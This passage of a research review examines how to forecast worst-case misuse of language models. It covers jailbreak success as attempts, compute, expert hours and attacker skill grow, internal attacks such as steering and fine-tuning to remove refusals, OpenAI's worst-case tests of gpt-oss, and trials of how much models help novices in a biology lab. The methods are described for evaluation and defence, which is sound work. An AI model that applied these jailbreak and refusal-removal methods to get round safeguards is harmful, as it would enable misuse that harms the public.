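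Evaluators can no longer count on jailbreaks to make a strong model less capable and so limit its misuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the loss of capability shrinks as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost very little under nearly all of them. The questions were about harmless biology, so the result may not carry over exactly to dangerous requests. But if jailbreak prompts leave a strong model's abilities intact, testing it with an internal attack that damages those abilities is likely to underestimate worst-case misuse.

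Defences can do similar damage, and that damage can look like resistance to attack. Qi and colleagues report that TAR's second version solved about 5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74 percent for the original model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two common unlearning methods had left the model's general behaviour largely intact, and the attack restored 27 and 30 points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had already ruined the model.

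Measuring general ability only before and after an attack can also miss the point at which the model is most dangerous. A model may recover suppressed knowledge early in fine-tuning and then lose its ability to reason as training continues. *TamperTest* tracks both safety and general ability throughout the attack, so an evaluator can report the point at which the model complied with harmful requests and was most capable of carrying them out.

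## How attack success grows with attempts, compute and skill

To turn an internal test result into a forecast, an evaluator must know how much effort real attackers need to get the same result with prompts. Researchers have measured that effort in attempts, computation, expert hours and attacker skill. Each measure gives a usable curve for prompt attacks on some models. But no published study seems to have compared prompt attacks and internal attacks at equal success rates across a range of models, which is needed to estimate an acceleration factor.

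### Repeated attempts

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the user sends it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000.

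Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful reply from a model that looks safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B answered once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1.0 to 27 percent, so most of the difference between the two models did not show up with a single answer per request.

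*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapted repeated stress testing from electronics to language models. The study gave four models about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, repeated each prompt up to 100 times, and treated every answer as a trial with some probability of failure. All four models failed some of the time, although they had scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 on a safety test with three answers per prompt. Google's small Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B 1.3 percent. Counting gibberish and refusing too little as failures too raises the rates to 19.5 and 7.8 percent, and narrows the gap between the models from a factor of 4.2 to 2.5.

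Broadwater calls this kind of test accelerated because it gathers evidence about rare failures faster than ordinary testing does, not because anything wears out. The test also stresses the model by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. In a preliminary run on Gemma, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the failure rate from 5.5 to 7.6 percent, an acceleration factor of only 1.4. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to 3 percent at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the higher setting may have just produced fewer garbled answers. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who assumed that a higher temperature leads to more failures would have been wrong about this model.

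### Why attempts are not interchangeable

The formula for repeated attempts overestimates success when *p* is an average over requests with different chances of success. Suppose one request in ten has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding at each attempt, and the rest never succeed. The average chance is 1 in 1,000, so the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts at every request will break 63 percent of them. But the attacker breaks 10 percent, and further attempts achieve nothing.

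Variety of this kind shapes the curves that researchers observe. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to the text of a request until one version works. The share of requests broken, *S*, followed a power law,

−log *S* = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The fit allowed forecasts from a tenth as many samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives such laws from requests that each follow the simple formula but have different chances of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts per request to estimate how those chances vary, and from that the success rate after many attempts.

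In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the power law has a fixed exponent. Biroli sent 400 harmful requests to two Qwen models 10,000 times each, adding fresh random noise to the embeddings at every attempt. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, so an evaluator who extended a fixed power law from early attempts would expect too many requests to survive. Biroli fitted a different statistical model to data from 100 noise variations per request, with 300 replies to each variation. Its forecasts of the surviving share were typically off by about 23 percent for attacks with up to 10,000 variations and one reply to each. The method from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* was off by 66 percent on one Qwen model and 95 percent on the other.

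Biroli's model adapts the Arrhenius formula. The chance of success at one attempt is

*p* = exp(−*α* − *η*/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature setting, *α* is a barrier that belongs to the request, and *η* is a second barrier that changes with each random variation. Only the second barrier responds to temperature. With *α* = 2 and *η* = 3, raising *T* from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the chance of success by 2.7. If both barriers responded, as in a pure Arrhenius formula, the factor would be 5.3. When Biroli used data from one temperature to predict results at four others, the pure formula's errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times as large.

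The forecasts are more trustworthy than the success rates they are based on. Human reviewers checked a sample of replies that the main automated grader had marked as harmful and agreed with only 14 percent of its verdicts. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter grader, and the forecasts held up.

Human attackers and adaptive programs also learn from failure, so their attempts depend on one another. Even so, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that later attempts were less productive. Under an attack that refines its prompts step by step, 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, new successes were much rarer. The attack succeeds early on easy requests, leaving the hard ones for later steps. Once a model is deployed, its provider may also ban a persistent user or fix the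 weakness.

### Computation

Some attempts use far more compute than others, so *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured effort in arithmetic operations rather than attempts. Reading or writing *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations, and the researchers added up the operations used by the target model, the grader and any model that helped the attacker. They ran three prompt attacks, for up to ten steps each, on 200 harmful requests. One attack used the target model's gradients to search for tokens, one had another language model rewrite the request, and one wrapped the request in ready-made templates.

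The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

| Model | Token search | Templates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 13.4 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 22.8 | 18 |
| Qwen3 4B | never reached half | 21.2 | – |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 24.5 | 7.7 |

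Within one family of models, the ratio between the effort needed for two prompt attacks, a template attack and a token search, rose more than sevenfold. Extra safety training made the template attack slightly harder and the token search much more effective. The effort also varied with the subject. For the safety-trained model, it was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime. Since the ratio between two prompt attacks varies this much, a stable ratio between prompt attacks and fine-tuning seems unlikely.

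Computation is also a poor measure of what holds attackers back. The most compute-intensive runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or three minutes each. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of jailbreaks copied from the internet would count as zero operations. Attackers can also search on a small model and use the result on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues found token strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model that worked for 15 percent of requests on the much larger Qwen3 8B, though further searching did not raise that share.

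### Expert hours

The best public figures on human effort come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, for every system they tested. They took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system's biological safeguards. For another system, released six months later, they had to invent a new attack and needed more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

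The time an attack takes depends heavily on what content the attacker wants and which company's model they target. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that plays the attacker), compared 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies and colleagues took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to jailbreak different companies' latest models. In 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

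These hours reflect real attackers' effort better than a count of operations does, but each figure comes from one expert team working on one system. The UK AI Security Institute thinks a novice would take far longer. Better tools can also reduce the hours needed, even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, for example, the institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

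*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how an evaluator could use such times. It simulates attackers who are partway through a project when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Suppose this happens on day 30, and 30 days of work against the safeguards gives the same chance of success as 5 days with an unprotected model. The simulated attacker then continues as if on day 5 with the unprotected model. The acceleration factor is 6 at that point, but the method doesn't assume that it stays constant, because it compares two whole curves of success against time.

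### Skill

Two attackers with the same number of attempts may do very differently. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as stand-ins for human attackers of varying skill. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing, then had them write prompts to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. A weight attack on an open model can also endanger a closed one in this way. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded the best result among four attack methods.

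They measured skill by the score *m* on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and defined the capability gap between attacker and target as

gap = log[*m*_attacker / (1 − *m*_attacker)] − log[*m*_target / (1 − *m*_target)]

For most targets, the log-odds of success rose in a straight line with the gap. The median line across targets was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a skilled human would score 89.8 percent on the test. The line then predicts that the human would succeed on 64 percent of requests against a target that scores 80 percent, 31 percent against a target with the same score as the human, and 11 percent against a target that scores 95 percent. The curve for one family, Qwen2.5, matched results on closed models from Google and OpenAI that the researchers had left out of the fit. The median line excludes four early Llama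 models, which resisted attacks much better than their scores implied.

The UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097) in data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. The institute attributes robustness mainly to how much a company invests in its defences. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, which removes some of the differences in defence that matter in real products. The institute's evidence is therefore probably more informative about closed systems with several layers of safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues' forecast also assumes that the attacker's skill stays fixed, but a person can use a newer model to help write prompts.

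### Internal attacks on the same scale

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how engineering methods apply to AI. It describes three kinds of accelerated test: raising the rate of use, making the input data harder, and worsening the operating conditions, for example by making software tools fail. None alters the model's activations or weights.

Making more attempts raises the rate of use, like testing a washing machine by running it 14 times as often. The model and the prompt stay the same, so the failures should be ones that users could also encounter. Internal attacks are more like testing the machine under extra heat, since they change the conditions inside the model and may produce a different kind of failure. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself before the test. Even for rates of use, Pan and colleagues warn against assuming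 that failures are independent. In their analysis of self-driving cars, Waymo's apparent fall in failures per mile was no longer distinguishable from zero after they allowed for clustering in the data.

Biroli's experiments include one of the few comparisons of an internal attack and a prompt attack on the same model. On the smaller Qwen model, random changes to the text succeeded on 1.2 percent of attempts for the median request. Random noise in the embeddings succeeded on 0.1 to 4.5 percent, depending on its strength. Measured in attempts, the acceleration factor therefore ranged from about a twelfth to nearly 4. The two attacks' curves had different constants but the same mathematical form, which is mildly encouraging. Neither attack searched for a weakness, so the result provides little evidence about skilled attackers.

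The same data contradict the engineers' assumption that a given stress speeds up failure by the same factor in every unit. When Biroli raised the embedding noise by 58 percent, the fitted chance of success for a typical request rose about 29-fold, but the differences between requests shrank. If the requests kept their order of difficulty, the increase was about 13-fold for a fairly easy one and 62-fold for a fairly hard one. A factor measured on easy requests would be several times too low for hard ones.

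Angell and colleagues come closest to a proper conversion from test stress to use conditions. They steer a model away from refusal, sample its replies, and correct each harmful reply for how much more probable steering made it:

estimate = average of [P(reply | unaltered) / P(reply | steered)] × *h*

where *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 steered replies are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as probable under steering. The estimated risk in the unaltered model is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

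The steered and unaltered models' probabilities give the exact acceleration factor for each reply, whereas an engineer has to infer it from a formula. A harmful reply that only steering could produce gets a weight near zero, so extraneous failures barely affect the estimate. Masked failures remain a problem. If the unaltered model's typical harmful replies are rare under steering, a small sample may contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the unaltered model's probabilities into the steered model's, or by letting the unaltered model finish the reply.

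The conversion applies to one request in one wording. The researchers found that even innocent rewordings can change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for a plain request doesn't predict the effect of a clever prompt. They used extreme value statistics to extend their estimates to untested requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had used a similar approach to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 queries from as few as 100. The forecasts' errors, on a log scale, were about 30 percent smaller than those of a standard bell-curve fit. Such forecasts suit queries drawn from the same pool as the test queries, but an attacker looks for queries outside that pool.

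Methods that search for unusual inputs can underestimate the probability of a rare output, while internal methods can overestimate it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often small models would produce a chosen, very rare token. Searching for inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens the input search often found nothing and so gave an estimate of zero, while an internal method tended to estimate too high. Their own internal method breaks a rare event into likelier steps, so that a one in a billion event could become nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each. This method was usually less biased, but they note that an overestimate may be preferable when missing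 a failure would be catastrophic.

Other comparisons of effort are harder to use. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports that a prompt attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 1.2 times as many operations per success as a steering attack (0.62 trillion versus 0.53 trillion). But a model of that size needs about 0.14 trillion operations per token, so either figure would cover fewer than five tokens, and the units are probably wrong. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but this comparison is between different models with different safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of access to the weights.

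Even a factor measured carefully in the laboratory would need checking against real use. Pan and colleagues point out that public records of AI incidents rarely include the number of queries or hours of use over which the incidents occurred. Such records can show which failures happen, but nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

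## Worst-case tests that developers ran before release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing how much effort attackers will need to misuse it. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find the worst case by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI could not have undone a mistaken release, because nobody can recall published weights. The larger of the two versions, gpt-oss-120b, has reached more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

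### The attacker that OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match.

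To remove refusals, the developers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. The resulting helpful-only model kept its score on a general science test. To make the model better at biology and hacking, they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a capability as "High" if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below that level, but it treated the newer ChatGPT agent as High. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3 and, in biology, also with three leading Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

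### Results in biology

The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above most individuals, but not above their most common answers |
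| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three | Below the best fifth |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

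Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and from the browser. On the questions about biological threats, for example, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts' rough average of 20 percent. New skills learned in training seem to have contributed much less. Wallace and colleagues made a set of faulty lab protocols for the model to practise on, yet it still fell short of experts at finding the errors.

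### Results in hacking

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions and tested it on professional-level challenges that it hadn't seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The released model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The browser gave useful information only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

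The researchers also estimated what persistence would achieve, using a variant of the formula for repeated attempts:

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success at one attempt. An *α* below 1 accounts for attempts that add less because they resemble earlier ones. If *α* were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

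A harder test put the models in five simulated computer networks and asked them to carry out a whole attack. No model completed any of the five without help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 30 trials per test. If each network had its own 30 trials, 30 failures on one network are consistent with a true success rate of up to 9.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 12 times would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A test on which every model scores zero also can't show which model is closest to succeeding.

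### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even after strong fine-tuning. The company also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in dangerous biology. Both conclusions contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model in biology. If those two models had come out a few weeks later, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance over other open models.

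Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if each one adds little. If ten models in a row each beat the previous best score by 3 points, the best score would rise by 30 points without any single release standing out. They therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

Outsiders can't check the judgement of absolute risk, because OpenAI has not published the thresholds for High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the fine-tuning method before release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

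The margin may have been small. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. The exception was the test on published protocols, which has only 108 questions. If a model scores around 42 percent, the median expert's result, the choice of questions alone creates an uncertainty of about 9 points either way. OpenAI then added the test on unpublished protocols, but it has only 52 questions, so its uncertainty is about 13 points. Outsiders can't work out a safety factor for gpt-oss because the threshold is secret and the scores are imprecise.

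The outside review was useful but limited in scope. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI ruled out any recommendation that would take more than 14 business days to carry out. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. In all, the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

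### The severity of the test

OpenAI's fine-tuning was a far more serious attack than Che and colleagues' brief ones, and few criminals could afford it. It was still not the strongest attack possible. The model card calls the biology tests an attempt to find the upper bound of the model's abilities, but describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds because better tools could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic. One reviewer recommended giving the model several attempts at every task and keeping the best. OpenAI did this for some tests but did not repeat the rest because it expected too little gain.

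The researchers also did not train the model at length on ordinary biology texts. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, so an attacker might gain by putting the missing material back. Wallace and colleagues argue that this may not bring quick gains. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen the full datasets, and the two did about equally well in biology. This evidence is indirect because the models also differ in other ways. The direct test would be a long retraining run like the one O'Brien and colleagues carried out on their filtered models.

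Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. They used jailbreak prompts to overcome the rivals' refusals and mostly tested them without a browser, though as a partial substitute they included a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1. The comparison therefore understates the rivals' worst case. This makes the conclusion about gpt-oss more cautious, because a fine-tuned model that only matches rivals without fine-tuning would probably trail them if they were fine-tuned too.

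OpenAI also relied on a less cautious comparison, of the models as released and without browsers. Suppose two models both score 40 percent as released, and fine-tuning raises one to 60 and the other to 45. Comparing the released versions would show no difference, but publishing the first would give attackers a much stronger tool.

Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon, so a high score doesn't show that a novice could complete those steps in a laboratory. The tests also cover only some of the skills involved, so a low score doesn't fully rule out that possibility. Nor do they measure the risk to other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because they are monitored.

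The assumptions about the attacker may also become outdated, because the gpt-oss weights will still be available in five years and nobody knows what tools attackers will have by then. For example, training data may become easier to get. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) fine-tuned four older open models on seemingly harmless scientific answers from a frontier model, to see how much this improved their knowledge of chemical weapons. Such answers should become more useful as frontier models improve. METR also points out that OpenAI's assumptions exclude some attackers with more resources. For example, a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone else could then misuse it.

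No outside team seems to have published a result that exceeds OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss. This supports the estimate only weakly, because few researchers have a million dollars to spend on such a test, and anyone who succeeded for criminal purposes would keep it secret.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Thinking Machines has joined the developer of gpt-oss in reporting a test of this kind on a leading open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company also had four outside organisations test Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that some of the tests used "refusal-suppressed variants"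 to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, which is the same kind of relative judgement that OpenAI made. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores don't measure. Inkling's size is a modest obstacle to misuse. It has 975 billion parameters, and even its compressed version needs several expensive graphics processors with at least 600 gigabytes of memory between them. Customers of the company's fine-tuning service can avoid that cost, but the company can monitor their use and cut off their access.

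Some developers justify publishing weights by saying they filtered dangerous material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this safeguard in models that work with proteins instead of language. Filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection did not always survive fine-tuning, so developers who rely on filtering still need to test whether fine-tuning undoes it.

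### Helpful-only models as an upper estimate

Developers of closed models use only the first half of OpenAI's method. They train a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse, test its dangerous abilities, and never release it. Users of the public version have to get past refusals and often classifiers, which are separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. Testing the helpful-only version shows what users could get if they got past these safeguards every time. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as a stand-in for attackers who jailbreak the model or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The gpt-oss model card reports that OpenAI also made helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

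Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested several versions that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One of them, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had no biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the railfree version scored 69.8 percent on a test of evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The railfree version of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8 percent.

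By those scores, the two models are about equally dangerous, with GPT-6 Astra slightly worse. But their refusals differed greatly. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, while the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. In some of the other cases, it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then helped, which could still teach the user something. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The railfree score would not have revealed the problem or the fix.

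A helpful-only score estimates a model's ability, not how often attackers defeat the public model's safeguards. SecureBio found that every version with the full production safeguards refused every prompt in its test, but that result covers only those prompts. SecureBio notes that attackers could bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI could switch the classifiers off for trusted customers. To forecast misuse, a company needs both the helpful-only score and a measure of the effort it takes to defeat the safeguards.

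In its tests of biological knowledge, SecureBio separated ability from refusal another way, by leaving refused questions out of the score. Scored this way, GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off got about 61 percent on a virology test, compared with 21.6 percent for experts. This estimate is fair only if the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the others. Testing a railfree version avoids that assumption because the model answers nearly every question.

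A helpful-only score can be too low to serve as an upper estimate of ability, because removing refusals doesn't give a model the better tools and extra attempts that real users may have. For gpt-oss, much of the gain in biology came from the browser, so an evaluator who had only removed refusals would have underestimated the threat. The model never refused hacking tasks, so a helpful-only version would have added nothing to an ordinary test of hacking.

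A user may also combine models, for instance by giving the innocent parts of a task to a strong closed model and the harmful parts to a weaker open one. Testing a helpful-only version of the closed model probably covers this risk if that model is better at every part of the task, but may miss it if the open model has a specialist skill that the closed one lacks.

### Elicitation and safety margins in official guidance

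The most detailed official expectations come from the European Union. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the EU AI Act's safety requirements for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects developers to test such models. The code is voluntary, so companies may comply with the Act in other ways. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules, including the power to recall a model, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

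The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements for elicitation. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the testers. Elicitation must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The suggested methods include fine-tuning, better tools, better prompts and more computing time per answer.

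Matching the attacker, unlike overstress, means testing the model under its conditions of use, with evaluators as skilled as the people who might misuse it. The code addresses the remaining uncertainty separately with a safety margin, which should allow for gaps in earlier evaluations and for safeguards that may fail. For an open-weight model, matching the attacker seems to require fine-tuning. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, a helpful-only test gives evaluators more access than an attacker would have, though the attacker may still have better tools.

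In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should act at a lower score on tests of dangerous abilities when a model's weights will be public. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Tse and colleagues reason that safeguards and access controls remove some of the risk from a closed model, but that a developer loses most of those controls once it releases the weights. They also expect the misuse of very large open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning such models takes so much computing power. This is a reason to assume an attacker at least as strong as the one OpenAI assumed.

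Developers have no standard way to choose the attack or the size of the margin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that without common tests, developers may miss harmful abilities or add superficial safeguards that only improve their scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but says nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously under realistic tampering.

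## Evidence from human trials and real misuse

Manufacturers can compare an accelerated test with the failures that customers later report. For language models, the closest equivalents to those reports are trials that measure how much a model helps people and developers' reports of misuse they have caught. So far, test results have been a poor guide to what people achieve with a model. In the largest laboratory trial published by early 2026, novices gained no significant advantage from models that beat experts on written tests. Skilled hackers, however, have used a model to do most of the work in a real espionage campaign.

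### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, an obstacle that a real offender would face.

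Between June and August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. Their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They received goals and safety training, but no protocols or technical help. The main outcome measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

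| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with models and five without. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

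The secondary results lean towards a small benefit. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models raise success at a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The one significant result in the table needs some caution because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. A simple correction for four tasks would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.1.

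The main result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks, five times the actual share. The virologists' median was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent. Specialists who knew how well models did on tests still could not reliably use that knowledge to predict what novices would do.

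### From test scores to laboratory results

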